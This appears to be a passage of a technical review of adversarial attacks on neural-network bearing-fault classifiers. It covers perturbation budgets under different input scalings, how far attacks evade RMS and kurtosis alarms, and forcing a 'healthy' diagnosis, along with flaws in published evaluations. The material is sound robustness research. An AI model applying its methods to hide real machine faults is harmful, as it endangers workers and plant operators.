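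A healthy bearing's vibration signal might have a peak about 3 times its RMS. Its scaled RMS is then 0.33, and the signal-to-noise ratio is at least 10.5 dB. If a fault causes sharp impacts, the peak might be 8 times the RMS, so the scaled RMS is 0.125 and the ratio can fall to about 2 dB. Relative to signal energy, the same ε therefore allows about seven times as much perturbation energy in the fault signal as in the healthy one.

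Scaling each window by its mean and standard deviation, as Ding and Jia do, gives it an RMS of 1, so ε is a fraction of the RMS whatever the shape of the signal. The next table gives the lowest ratio of vibration energy to perturbation energy that a budget of 0.1 allows under each method. It counts only the vibration and assumes windows symmetric around their mean.

| Peak ÷ RMS of the vibration | Scaled by mean and standard deviation | Scaled to −1 to 1 | Scaled to 0 to 1 |
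|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 dB | 10.5 dB | 4.4 dB |
| 5 | 20 dB | 6.0 dB | 0 dB |
| 8 | 20 dB | 1.9 dB | −4.1 dB |

Two studies that scale the signal differently could both report ε = 0.1 and yet differ by 24 dB in perturbation strength, a factor of about 250 in energy. Even scaling to −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1 makes a 6 dB difference, because 0.1 is 5% of the first range and 10% of the second. *SCS-JPGD* uses a budget of 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, which equals 0.018 on the scale that Lee, Kim and colleagues use, less than a fifth of their 0.1. For a window whose peak is 5 times its RMS, this budget keeps the signal-to-perturbation ratio at or above about 21 dB. When *SCS-JPGD* raises the budget to 0.05, which matches the 0.1 of Lee, Kim and colleagues, accuracy falls close to zero.

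Image budgets look similar as a share of the range. Mądry and colleagues allow a change of up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 3%. But every photograph has the same range, while each vibration window scaled to between −1 and 1 has its own. If a faulty window peaks at 2 g (one g is the acceleration of gravity) and a healthy one at 0.2 g, an ε of 0.1 on the scaled signal means 0.2 g in the first and 0.02 g in the second.

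This also means that clipping to the input range doesn't represent the limits of the sensor. Clipping after this scaling keeps the perturbed signal within the window's own minimum and maximum, but an accelerometer can usually record much larger values than those in an ordinary window. Someone who altered the signal before the scaling step could go beyond that minimum and maximum, and the software would then compute new ones. If the perturbation increased the magnitude of both extremes by 10%, for instance, all the other samples would shrink by about 9% before they reached the network.

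### What an RMS or kurtosis alarm would register

Whether an alarm would detect a perturbation depends on the perturbation's energy relative to that of the vibration. If the two signals are unrelated, their energies add. A perturbation 17.2 dB below the vibration adds 1/52 to the energy and so raises the RMS by about 1%. The table extends this to the other levels calculated earlier and gives the resulting kurtosis of a faulty window whose kurtosis was 10 before the attack. The calculation assumes that the perturbation changes every sample by +ε or −ε, as in FGSM.

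| Vibration energy relative to perturbation energy | RMS after the attack | Kurtosis after the attack (10 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 17.2 dB | 1% higher | 9.7 |
| 7.3 dB | 9% higher | 7.9 |
| 3 dB | 22% higher | 5.9 |
| −7 dB | about 2.4 times as high | 1.8 |

An alarm set at twice the normal RMS would miss the first three. The kurtosis alarm is even less useful against this kind of attack, because an alarm for bearing damage normally responds to a rise in kurtosis, and the perturbation lowers it. The perturbation fills the quiet stretches between bursts and makes the signal less spiky, so the kurtosis falls towards the healthy value of 3 and then below it. If the energies in Chen and Yan's measure exclude the offset, their attacks would probably trigger neither alarm. If the energies include the offset, PGD would more than double the RMS of a window like the one in the illustration.

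These figures are approximate because a perturbation computed from the gradient can be correlated with the signal, and could then raise the RMS by more or less than the table shows.

### Random noise of much greater energy does less harm

Recent networks keep high accuracy in random noise with several times the energy of the signal. Ding and Jia report that their network, which combines the waveform and its spectrum, falls from 99.75% accuracy on clean CWRU windows to 92.50% at −4 dB. At that noise level, the WDCNN they trained for comparison did slightly worse, and even a small LeNet reached 84.41%.

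Liu and colleagues tested their network at −6 dB, where the noise has four times the energy of the signal. They write that at this level the impacts are almost completely buried in noise and can't be told apart by eye. The network suppresses noise with a wavelet transform, which splits the signal into frequency bands, and then combines three representations of the result. On the ten CWRU classes, it reached 99.24% with no load on the motor and between 99.54% and 99.68% at the three higher loads.

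In *LSR-Net*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested a small network, designed for cheap hardware at the machine, on recordings from Paderborn University in Germany. At a signal-to-noise ratio of −8 dB, where the noise has 6.3 times the power of the signal, the network averaged 96.5% accuracy with Gaussian noise and 97.1% with Laplace noise, which contains more extreme values. At 0 dB it averaged 99.4% and 99.5%. The task has only three classes (healthy, inner-race fault and outer-race fault), so it is easier than the ten-class CWRU task.

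Ding and Jia added random noise during training, and the other two groups seem to have added noise to their data before splitting it into training and test sets. The networks therefore learned from the same kind of noise that was in the test data, and a network trained on clean recordings would do worse.

Liu and colleagues justify the choice of Gaussian noise by noting that it has the highest entropy of all disturbances of equal power, meaning it is the least predictable. They therefore regard it as the hardest random interference, and infer that a network that stays accurate at −6 dB should cope with any stationary noise, which is noise whose statistical properties don't change over time. Even if that holds for real machine noise, it doesn't extend to an adversarial perturbation, which an attacker computes from the network and the particular window.

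If Chen and Yan's energies exclude the offset, the FGSM perturbation that defeated their WDCNN on nearly every window had about 1/200 as much energy, relative to the signal, as the noise in Liu and colleagues' test. This is within the limit from the linear calculation in the previous section, where a gradient-sign perturbation could match the effect of random noise with up to 2,048 times its energy.

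The comparison changes if the energies include the offset. In the illustration, FGSM's perturbation would have about an eighth of the energy of Liu and colleagues' noise, and PGD's would have slightly more than the noise. FGSM's 3 dB is also below 4 dB, the lowest signal-to-noise ratio at which a WDCNN trained on clean recordings tolerated random noise, so some of the attack's effect might come from its energy alone.

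Chen and Yan didn't compare the network's accuracy under their attack with its accuracy when random noise of the same energy is added to the same windows. Without that control, it is uncertain what share of the network's errors only a calculated perturbation could cause.

### Proposals for a more realistic limit

There is no agreed measure of how realistic a vibration perturbation is. Time-series researchers have proposed several alternatives to limiting the change to each sample, mostly for other kinds of data, and each has weaknesses when applied to bearings.

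Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, limit how far an attack may change summary statistics such as RMS and kurtosis. They argue that the usual distance measures misjudge similarity between time series with sharp peaks and fast oscillations. In their experiments, even a small perturbation could move a signal farther from its original than signals of two different classes are from each other. Simple condition alarms monitor the same kind of statistics, so these limits would suit an attacker who has to avoid triggering one. But signals with the same RMS and kurtosis can have very different spectra, so an engineer could still notice the attack in the spectrum.

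Gu and colleagues try to make a perturbation less visible by removing its low frequencies and concentrating it in the stretch of the signal that best distinguishes the signal's class. The rest of the signal gets only a tenth as much perturbation. This reduced the size of the perturbation by about 17.4%, with about the same success rates as earlier attacks. The method relies on the idea that people see slow shifts more easily than fast oscillations. That may be true of a plotted curve, but a bearing's bursts often vibrate at several kilohertz, and engineers look for damage at those frequencies. The informative stretch is also hard to isolate, since the impacts recur throughout a window.

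Sokerin and colleagues replace the human observer with a second neural network, a detector trained to distinguish altered signals from originals. They train it first on strong attacks, then reduce the attack strength by a fifth at a time until its accuracy falls to 90% or below. The attacker then maximises the classifier's loss plus a term that rewards escaping the detector. The detector's error rate measures how well the attack is concealed, and a version trained on vibration could represent an automatic check in a factory. However, this measure depends on the detector, since a perturbation that escapes one may not escape another.

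A limit on the size of the perturbation is more physical when it is based on measured sensor noise. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) applies such a limit to signals that record lost particles in an accelerator, using realistic noise to set the limit for each time step. For a bearing, the equivalent would be a limit in units of acceleration, based on the variation between repeated recordings of the same machine. It would not depend on how a researcher scales the signal windows.

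The collimator study also tests an attack on overlapping windows, which attacks on single windows don't address. A monitoring system slides its window along a continuous recording, so the same sample appears in several windows. If each window starts one sample after the previous one, a sample can appear in 2,048 of them, and an attack that treats each window separately could give it 2,048 different values, although a sensor outputs only one. In the collimator experiment, a single perturbation across a run of overlapping windows reduced the network's confidence in the correct class throughout and changed the diagnosis to another class. The experiment used only one recording.

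Counterfactual explanations pose nearly the same problem as adversarial attacks, because they show which small change to an input would alter a classifier's output. Alavi and colleagues describe methods for time series that confine the change to one continuous stretch or add other constraints to keep the result plausible. These constraints are meant to help people understand a network's decision, but they could also be applied to an attack.

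Other researchers start from the cause of the perturbation. Papakostas (2025) reports experiments on a real production line with vibration data, in which the attacks simulate irregularities caused by maintenance or production work. Such attacks are realistic by construction, but their size is hard to compare with an ε. *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (2024) treats physical access to a sensor's surroundings as a weaker assumption than access to its data, since a working physical perturbation is harder to construct than a digital one.

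Until researchers agree on a measure, comparing two bearing studies requires at least the budget ε, the scaling rule and the energy of the vibration after any offset is removed. Lee, Kim and colleagues give the first two, so anyone with the CWRU recordings can calculate the third. Chen and Yan give the scaling range and an energy ratio but no ε, so the strength of their attacks is uncertain by about 14 dB in the example window.

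## How does forcing a chosen diagnosis differ from causing any error?

How large a perturbation an attacker needs depends on the goal as well as on the scaling of the signal. Any wrong diagnosis may be enough to discredit a monitoring system, but an attacker who wants a damaged bearing to keep running needs the network to output "healthy". Both attacks use the same gradient calculation, but forcing a chosen diagnosis usually takes a larger perturbation and more steps.

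### Two objectives and a change of sign

An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true class y, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for the target class y′.

| | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | raise J(θ, x + δ, y) | lower J(θ, x + δ, y′) |
| FGSM | δ = ε × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)) | δ = −ε × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y′)) |
| PGD | xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y))) | xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ − α × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y′))) |
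| Success | any diagnosis except y | diagnosis y′ |

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) and Chen and Yan both give the one-step formulas. To force a chosen diagnosis, the attacker has to change both the label and the sign, because changing only the label would push the window away from the target class.

The targeted formula doesn't contain the true class. An attacker who wants every window diagnosed as healthy can therefore apply it to all of them without knowing whether the bearing has a fault, or which one.

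The four-class window from the earlier sections has logits of 1 for healthy, 0 for ball, 4 for inner race and 2 for outer race. If the target class is healthy, the derivatives of the loss with respect to these logits are −0.96, 0.02, 0.83 and 0.11, in the same order. The attack therefore raises the healthy logit and lowers the other three to reduce the loss. An untargeted attack on the same window instead pushes the prediction mainly towards outer race, which has the second-highest logit.

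With only two classes, such as healthy and faulty, forcing a chosen diagnosis is the same as causing any error. The two probabilities add up to 1, so raising the loss for one class lowers the loss for the other, and FGSM gives the same perturbation for both goals.

### How far away each wrong diagnosis is

A linear classifier shows why a chosen diagnosis can cost more. It gives each class j a score sⱼ, which is the sum of the samples times that class's weights, plus a constant. The gap between the true class and class j is then also a weighted sum, and its weights are the differences between the two classes' weights. A perturbation within the budget ε can shrink the gap by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences. The smallest budget at which class j catches up with the true class is therefore

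εⱼ = (s_y − sⱼ) / (sum over all samples of |w_y − wⱼ|)

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives this formula and notes that the classifier first makes an error at the smallest εⱼ. An untargeted attack needs only that budget, so it never needs a larger one than a targeted attack.

Suppose a vibration window from a bearing with an inner-race fault gets a score of 5 for inner race, and for each wrong class, the absolute differences between its weights and the inner-race weights add up to 20.

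| Wrong class | Score | Gap to inner race | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 4 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Healthy | 2 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Outer race | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |

At ε = 0.1, the untargeted attack succeeds, and the network outputs "ball". Attacks targeting "healthy" or "outer race" fail, so the attacker can force only one of the three target diagnoses.

The budgets for healthy and outer race are minimums, because the target's score has to exceed every other class's score, not only that of the true class. A perturbation with a budget of 0.15 can close the gap of 3 between inner race and healthy, but if it also raises the ball score by more than 1 relative to inner race, the network outputs "ball". The budget for ball is exact, because no other class can reach inner race's score at a budget of 0.05.

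The wrong class with the highest score isn't always the easiest to reach. If the weight differences between outer race and inner race added up to 100 instead of 20, outer race would need a budget of only 0.04, less than ball. The budget also depends on the direction of the change. If a healthy window had a gap of 6 to inner race and the faulty window had a gap of 3 to healthy, with the same weight differences, the false alarm would need at least twice the budget of the missed fault.

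In a neural network, the gradients of the scores take the place of the weights, and they change with the input window. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore use the current gradients to estimate the nearest wrong class, move the input to the estimated boundary and repeat until the class changes. On their image classifiers, the resulting perturbations were on average about five times smaller than FGSM's.

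In Carlini and Wagner's tests on images of handwritten digits, their best attack needed an average perturbation of 1.94 to force the easiest wrong digit, 3.47 for one chosen at random and 6.03 for the hardest. These figures are the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. They describe an untargeted attack as a substitute for attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the result closest to the original, one that takes less computation but is often less accurate.

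A single gradient step often fails to reach a target class far from the original one. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and found that targeted FGSM with random targets succeeded less than 3% of the time. Increasing ε lowered the success rate of targeted FGSM but raised that of the untargeted version. Targeted attacks that took ten smaller steps had high success rates on all 18 networks. This fits the linear account, which holds less well for larger perturbations. Bearing classifiers have far fewer classes, but targeted attacks were also much less successful than untargeted ones on most of the networks in Chen and Yan's study.

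### How an untargeted attack can miss an error within reach

The best possible untargeted attack never needs a larger perturbation budget than a targeted one. But a real attack follows the gradient of a loss, and it can fail even when a perturbation within the budget would cause a wrong diagnosis.

Cross-entropy measures how unlikely the true class has become, not whether another class has overtaken it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates this with two outputs. In a ten-class version, the first output gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each, so the diagnosis is still correct but the loss is 2.21. The second gives the true class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, so the diagnosis is wrong but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy will choose the first output and miss the error.

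An attack can also fail because its search starts in the wrong place. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a one-value input and three classes. Lowering the value by ε causes an error, while raising it brings another class's score closer to the true class's without overtaking it. PGD follows the gradient from its starting point, so a random start fails half the time, and at least one of two random starts succeeds with a probability of 75%.

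To avoid missing possible errors, an attack can aim at each wrong class separately and keep any success. On a linear classifier, this always finds an error if one exists within the budget. In a million trials with random three-class linear classifiers, ordinary PGD with two starts succeeded 96.16% of the time when an error was possible, and 92.39% when only one wrong class could be reached within the budget.

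There is no such guarantee for neural networks. Gowal and colleagues' method, which runs a series of targeted attacks, reduced the accuracy of a digit classifier from Mądry's laboratory to 88.36%, but they reduced it to 88.21% using ordinary PGD with carefully tuned settings. *Robust Adversarial Attacks on Imperfect Deep Neural Networks in Fault Classification* (2024) also uses a series of targeted attacks, against industrial fault classifiers whose class boundaries are imperfect because data were scarce or poor. Its method uses the network's probabilities and a confidence score to decide which classes to target and in what order.

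### When the gradient vanishes

An untargeted attack can fail against a very confident network even if the network is vulnerable. When the true class has a probability close to 1, the derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits are all close to 0, and so is the gradient that backpropagation computes from them.

In the worked example, the logits of 5, 4, 2 and 1 give inner race a probability of 70%. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes no diagnosis, and the budgets stay the same because the gaps and the weights grow by the same factor. But the probability of a ball fault falls from 26% to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the derivative for the ball logit falls with it. This is near the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, so multiplying the derivative by other small numbers during backpropagation easily gives exactly zero. FGSM and PGD then leave the samples unchanged,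 and the network seems robust.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published image classifier whose gradient was zero in almost every entry and on which 100 steps of PGD had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack much more effective.

Targeted attacks don't start with a vanishing gradient. If the network is certain of an inner-race fault and the target is healthy, the derivative of the loss is about −1 with respect to the healthy logit and +1 with respect to the inner-race logit. According to *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), the gradient fades later, as the target's probability approaches 1. By then the attack on that network has succeeded, so the fading mainly matters to an attacker who wants a wide margin, for instance so the perturbation also works on other networks.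 *Everywhere Attack* (2025) describes a loss that avoids the fading by raising the target's logit directly.

A loss based on the difference between logits avoids the vanishing gradient. For an untargeted attack, this loss is the highest wrong logit minus the true class's logit. Its derivatives with respect to those logits are +1 and −1 however confident the network is, and it is positive exactly when the diagnosis is wrong. For a targeted attack, the loss is the target's logit minus the highest of the others, which is Carlini and Wagner's f with the sign reversed.

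Extreme scaling of the logits can still distort this loss, so Croce and Hein divide the gap by the difference between the highest and third-highest logits. Their targeted version also uses the fourth-highest logit, so it can be used on the four-class CWRU task but not on a three-class task like the Paderborn one.

The loss an attack uses affects how robust a network appears. Croce and Hein ran PGD on 43 image classifiers trained to resist attacks. With the best of the PGD settings they tried, average accuracy was 54.84% under cross-entropy and 50.42% under the score-gap loss, so the networks looked more robust under cross-entropy. Their standard test also includes targeted attacks toward nine wrong classes, which would cover every possible wrong diagnosis for a ten-class bearing network.

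### What each wrong diagnosis means in a plant

Lee and colleagues distinguish between missing a fault, which can lead to a breakdown and endanger workers, and diagnosing a fault in a healthy machine, which leads to a needless shutdown. The network can also mistake one fault for another. The next table counts the pairs of true and wrong diagnoses in the two usual labellings of the CWRU data.

| Wrong diagnosis | Likely result | Pairs with ten classes | Pairs with four classes |
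|---|---|---|---|
| Fault read as healthy | Missed alarm | 9 | 3 |
| Healthy read as fault | Needless stop | 9 | 3 |
| Fault read as one in another position | Wrong fault reported, possibly wrong repair | 54 | 6 |
| Fault read as a larger or smaller one in the same position | Replacement too early or too late | 18 | 0 |

A wrong repair is more likely in a gearbox, where mistaking a bearing fault for a gear fault could lead a mechanic to replace the wrong part.

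In the ten-class task, 72 of the 90 pairs are between two faults, so the average success rate over all pairs is a poor measure of missed alarms. An attack that could turn any fault into any other fault, but could never make a faulty window look healthy or a healthy one look faulty, would average 80% without ever causing a missed alarm. An attack that could only turn faults into "healthy" would average 10% and be far more dangerous.

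Chen and Yan expected this kind of imbalance. They argue that changing a fault diagnosis to "healthy" should be harder than changing it to another fault, because the plotted signals of some fault classes look clearly different from healthy ones. Visual differences between plots are weak evidence about a network's score gaps, but the wrong diagnoses in their untargeted attacks also clustered in a few fault classes, as one would expect if those classes were the closest.

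Experiments with random targets fall between the two settings. The attacker aims at one class for each window, as in any targeted attack, but the reported result averages over easy and hard targets. In the worked example at ε = 0.1, an untargeted attack would always succeed, an attack with a random target would succeed one time in three, and an attack aimed at the healthy class would always fail.

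Lee and colleagues use "random" in another sense. In their "random" scenario, the attack raises the loss for the true class while moving the window's spectrum towards that of a randomly chosen class. They score the result by how badly the network's diagnoses match the true ones, so any error counts and the scenario is closer to an untargeted attack. Their "targeted" scenario represents faults that the network classifies as healthy.

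Another common target is the class the network considers least likely. Kurakin and colleagues chose it in their work on photographed adversarial examples to get more striking mistakes, such as a dog labelled as an aeroplane. In the worked example, the least likely class would be an outer-race fault. It is the hardest class to reach, but diagnosing it would not be the most harmful mistake.

In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) assign a cost to every pair of true and wrong classes to reflect the actual harm of that error. They then count only the harmful errors, or weight each error by its cost. A plant operator could assign a high cost to missed alarms and a low one to confusing two sizes of the same fault.

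Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, combine such costs with a guarantee. Their classifier adds random noise to many copies of an input and outputs the class that wins the most votes. The vote shares give a radius, a limit on the square root of the perturbation's energy, within which no attack can change the result. Xin and colleagues prove that the radius against one chosen wrong class is never smaller than the radius against any error. For class j it is

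(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(pⱼ))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the winner's vote share, pⱼ is the share of class j, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. If inner race gets 70% of the votes, ball 25%, healthy 4% and outer race 1%, the radii are 0.60σ for ball, 1.14σ for healthy and 1.43σ for outer race. The guarantee against a missed alarm is therefore nearly twice as wide as the guarantee against any error.

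## How far does accuracy fall when the attacker knows the network?

On the CWRU recordings, an attacker who has the weights can reduce a near-perfect bearing classifier's accuracy to below that of random guessing, if any wrong diagnosis will do. The evidence that such an attacker can force a chosen diagnosis is much weaker, partly because some of the attacks tested don't seem to have worked properly. Most of the figures come from Chen and Yan, who made the first detailed study of both settings on vibration signals. They posted their paper in October 2021 and revised it in March 2022.

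### Chen and Yan's experiment

Chen and Yan used the drive-end recordings at 12 kHz and the usual ten classes, with 1,000 windows per class. They attacked six networks: WDCNN, LeNet, AlexNet, a residual network, a one-dimensional convolutional network called CNN1d, and a BiLSTM. All six were at least 99.43% accurate before the attacks.

Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues (2025) say in *Exposing Vulnerabilities* that Chen and Yan also used frequency-domain attacks, but FGSM and PGD altered only the vibration samples themselves.

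| Goal | Attack | Success rate across the six networks |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong diagnosis | FGSM | 65.80% to 97.50% |
| Any wrong diagnosis | PGD | 92.15% to 99.95% |
| One chosen wrong diagnosis | FGSM | 0.05% to 20.30% |
| One chosen wrong diagnosis | PGD | 0% to 31.25% on five networks, 96.50% on AlexNet |

In the untargeted rows, the remaining accuracy is roughly the share of predictions the attack didn't overturn. FGSM left the networks between about 2.5% and 34% accurate, and PGD left them between 0.05% and about 8%, all below the 10% that random guessing would give. Accuracy can fall below chance because the attack pushes the window towards a wrong class as well as hiding the evidence in it.

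All these success rates are multiples of 0.05%, which suggests that 2,000 windows were attacked, a fifth of the 10,000 in the experiment. If so, the attack failed on only one window where the rate is 99.95% and succeeded on only one where it is 0.05%. Sampling error would be at most about two percentage points, too little to explain the large gaps in the table. The real uncertainty is wider, because the windows come from a small number of recordings and a retrained network could behave differently.

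Because the untargeted errors clustered in a few fault classes, the targeted rates depend heavily on which targets Chen and Yan picked.

### PGD's advantage came with a larger perturbation

PGD beat FGSM in the untargeted attacks, but Chen and Yan measured its perturbations at 5 to 13 times the energy of FGSM's, depending on the network. Some of PGD's higher success rate must come from this extra energy, and the table doesn't separate that effect from the benefit of taking many small steps. At equal perturbation size, PGD would probably still beat FGSM on vibration data, as the many-step attack did in Ismail Fawaz and colleagues' tests on other time series, though perhaps by a smaller margin.

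The FGSM figures are more informative about small perturbations, but the size of those perturbations is uncertain by about 14 dB because of the input scaling.

### Did the networks resist the targeted attacks, or did the attacks fail?

A targeted attack can have a low success rate because the class it aims for is often farther from the input than the nearest wrong class, or because the attack was badly tuned or had a bug. A success rate is therefore only a lower limit on how vulnerable a network is.

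*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, notes that iterative attacks are strictly more powerful than single-step ones and should therefore do better. If an iterative attack does worse, it is often incorrect.

Chen and Yan's targeted attacks on CNN1d fail this test. Single-step FGSM made the network give the attacker's chosen diagnosis on 19.45% of windows, while PGD did so on none. CNN1d was probably not resisting PGD, for three further reasons.

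The first is that untargeted PGD succeeded on at least 92.15% of windows on every network, including CNN1d, so the gradient was usable.

Chance alone should also have produced some hits. If the targets were drawn at random from the nine wrong classes, an untargeted attack would still hit the target in a ninth of the windows it caused the network to misclassify, however its errors clustered. With a success rate of 92.15% or more, that is over 10% of all windows, yet the targeted attack hit its target in none.

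Finally, a successful attack was probably always possible. Chen and Yan's PGD equation doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, so the attacker could in principle replace the whole window with a recorded window from the target class, which CNN1d classifies correctly more than 99% of the time. A failed attack therefore probably reflects a flaw in the search.

The guide recommends plotting the loss against the number of steps for a single input. The loss should mostly fall, and if it doesn't, a smaller step may help. A step that is too large makes the window jump back and forth across the region the attacker wants to reach. The attack on CNN1d may have had this problem or a coding error, but a reader can't tell which without the missing step settings.

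*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), which criticises a published defence called Sabre, includes a reply that disputes this test, arguing that iterative attacks would do better only if they perturbed samples the network still classifies correctly. The reply is partly right, because an attack that keeps moving after it has succeeded can cross back over the decision boundary and fail. Careful evaluators therefore keep the best result from any step. But this effect would undo only some of an attack's successes, and it is unlikely to have undone all of PGD's on CNN1d. In Sabre's case the suspicion was justified, since the critique broke the defence by fixing a single line of code.

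Targeted PGD forced the chosen diagnosis on 96.50% of windows with AlexNet, three times the rate on any other network. AlexNet may be easier to push toward a chosen diagnosis, but all six networks learned the same task from the same recordings, and untargeted PGD defeated all of them. I expect better tuning would produce much higher targeted rates on the other five, as happened with image classifiers once attackers replaced one large step with ten small ones, but this is a guess until someone repeats the experiment.

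Chen and Yan also don't explain how they chose the target classes, so their targeted rates can't be read as rates of missed alarms. The near-zero rates suggest that they left out windows already in the target class, because otherwise an attack with no effect would score about 10% if every window had the same target.

### Two more checks, and what scaling does to them

A larger budget should never make an attack less successful, since the attacker doesn't have to use all of it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends checking this, and checking that accuracy falls to the level of random guessing when the budget is very large. For images with pixels between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 is enough, because it can turn any image solid grey.

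The same reasoning works for vibration, but the budget needed depends on how the input is scaled. If windows are scaled to between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker set every sample to 0.5, which makes all windows identical. If they are scaled to between −1 and 1, making them identical takes a budget of 1. If each window is scaled by its mean and standard deviation, flattening it takes a budget equal to its largest absolute value, which can be several standard deviations. If a ten-class network still scores well above 10% at these budgets, the attack was done incorrectly.

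The step size also has to suit the budget. *SCS-JPGD* lists 20 steps in its table of settings. With a budget of 0.05 and steps of 0.001, the attack can move a sample by at most 0.02, less than half of what the budget allows. Accuracy under this attack was 7.79% at one learning rate and 13.52% at another. With steps of 0.005, the attack could use its whole budget, and accuracy was zero at both learning rates. The networks had been trained on windows altered using the same settings, so the change of step size also affected their training, which may account for part of the difference. Still, the 13.52% figure alone would make the network seem slightly tougher than it was.

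### Why near-perfect scores on CWRU flatter the networks

The fall from 99% to almost nothing is striking partly because accuracy starts so high. The 99% figure overestimates how well the networks would do on a machine they weren't trained on.

The data is part of the reason. *TPA-AD* (2026), which tests methods for detecting faulty bearings, calls CWRU a relatively ideal laboratory dataset and notes that healthy and faulty signals differ clearly in amplitude and spectrum. Most of the methods it compares score close to the maximum.

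The bigger problem is how researchers divide the recordings between training and testing. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, describe two ways for information to leak between the sets. In the first, researchers cut one recording into windows and put some in each set, so both sets share whatever was peculiar to that recording. In the second, the sets come from different recordings of the same physical bearing, for example at different motor loads. This test may be less strict than it looks, because the bearing may have a signature that stays the same as the load changes. Rebuilding the test rig around a new bearing can also alter the vibration in ways unrelated to the fault. In either case, the network can get the right answer by recognising the bearing rather than the fault.

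A simulation by Vieira and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. They simulated 48 bearings, half of them faulty, and gave each window three features that indicate a fault and 48 that only identify the bearing. The fault features averaged 1.5 in a faulty bearing and 0 in a healthy one, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The best possible rule for new bearings averages the three and compares the result with 0.75. Averaging reduces the noise to 0.58, so the threshold lies 1.3 standard deviations from either mean and the rule is right 90.3% of the time. But when the test windows came from bearings in the training set, simple classifiers scored higher.

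The same happens with real recordings. According to Vieira and colleagues, four earlier studies found that accuracy dropped from near 100% to around 40–60% with stricter splits. That comparison is slightly unfair because holding bearings back for testing leaves fewer to train on, but the gap remained when Vieira and colleagues kept the trained network fixed and changed only the test windows. Methods other than neural networks are also affected. *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* tested six older statistical methods on recordings from McMaster and Paderborn universities, and their accuracy varied by over 40% depending on how the data were split.

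A few studies of the Paderborn recordings apparently trained and tested on different bearings and still did well, including the original study, which reached 98.3% accuracy. Vieira and colleagues tried to reproduce these results and couldn't.

Vieira and colleagues cite earlier reviews that found this problem in 40 of 41 studies using CWRU. In their own sample of 18 papers from 2025, eight split the windows at random, nine split them by operating condition, and one didn't explain its split. All 18 reported results above 94%.

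*Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset* (Hendriks, Dumond and Knox, 2022) proposes dividing the data by fault size, for example by training on two pit diameters and testing on the third. Each combination of fault type and size in CWRU is a different bearing, so this keeps the faulty bearings in the training and test sets separate. But the dataset has only one healthy set-up, and recordings from it still appear in both sets. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) also concludes that the typical division leaks information from the training set into the test set, and it replaces the usual single choice among classes with a separate yes-or-no question for each fault type.

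The ten-class task that Chen and Yan used can't be repaired in this way. If each fault class comes from a single bearing, there is no second bearing with the same label to test on. A network that correctly labels a 0.007-inch inner-race fault may only have learned to recognise that particular bearing.

Their windows probably overlapped as well. If each had the usual 2,048 samples, 1,000 windows placed end to end would last 171 seconds at 12 kHz, but a fault class has only about 40 seconds of recording, roughly ten at each of the four loads. Unless the recordings were split into training and test sets before being cut into windows, some test windows would share samples with training windows.

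Accuracy can also mislead on this task because only a tenth of the windows are healthy. A network that called every healthy window faulty could still score 90%.

Even with leakage, the perturbation causes the fall in accuracy, because accuracy is measured on the same windows before and after the attack. It is harder to say how leakage affects the size of the fall. A network that has nearly memorised a recording may classify its windows with high confidence, and those windows may lie far from any decision boundary, which would make them harder to attack than windows from a new bearing. Or the network may depend on faint quirks of the recording that a tiny perturbation can erase, which would make them easier to attack. Testing the attack on bearings held back from training would help to settle this, but the accuracy before the attack would have to be reported too. If a network is right on only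 half of the windows from a new bearing, an attack can lower its accuracy by at most 50 percentage points.

### Newer networks and other data

*SCS-JPGD* gives a more recent result and states the attack budget. It tests a network with three convolutional layers and batch normalisation on 12 kHz CWRU recordings, with four classes and inputs scaled from 0 to 1. The attack is a version of PGD that maximises cross-entropy, with a budget of 0.009 and 20 steps of 0.001. The paper lists the budget and steps as training settings, but they presumably apply to the test attack too. The table gives the results for the undefended network at four motor speeds.

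| Motor speed | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy under attack | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,730 rpm | 79.34% | 4.43% | 74.9 |
| 1,750 rpm | 70.07% | 8.06% | 62.0 |
| 1,772 rpm | 77.47% | 39.80% | 37.7 |
| 1,797 rpm | 91.39% | 1.84% | 89.6 |

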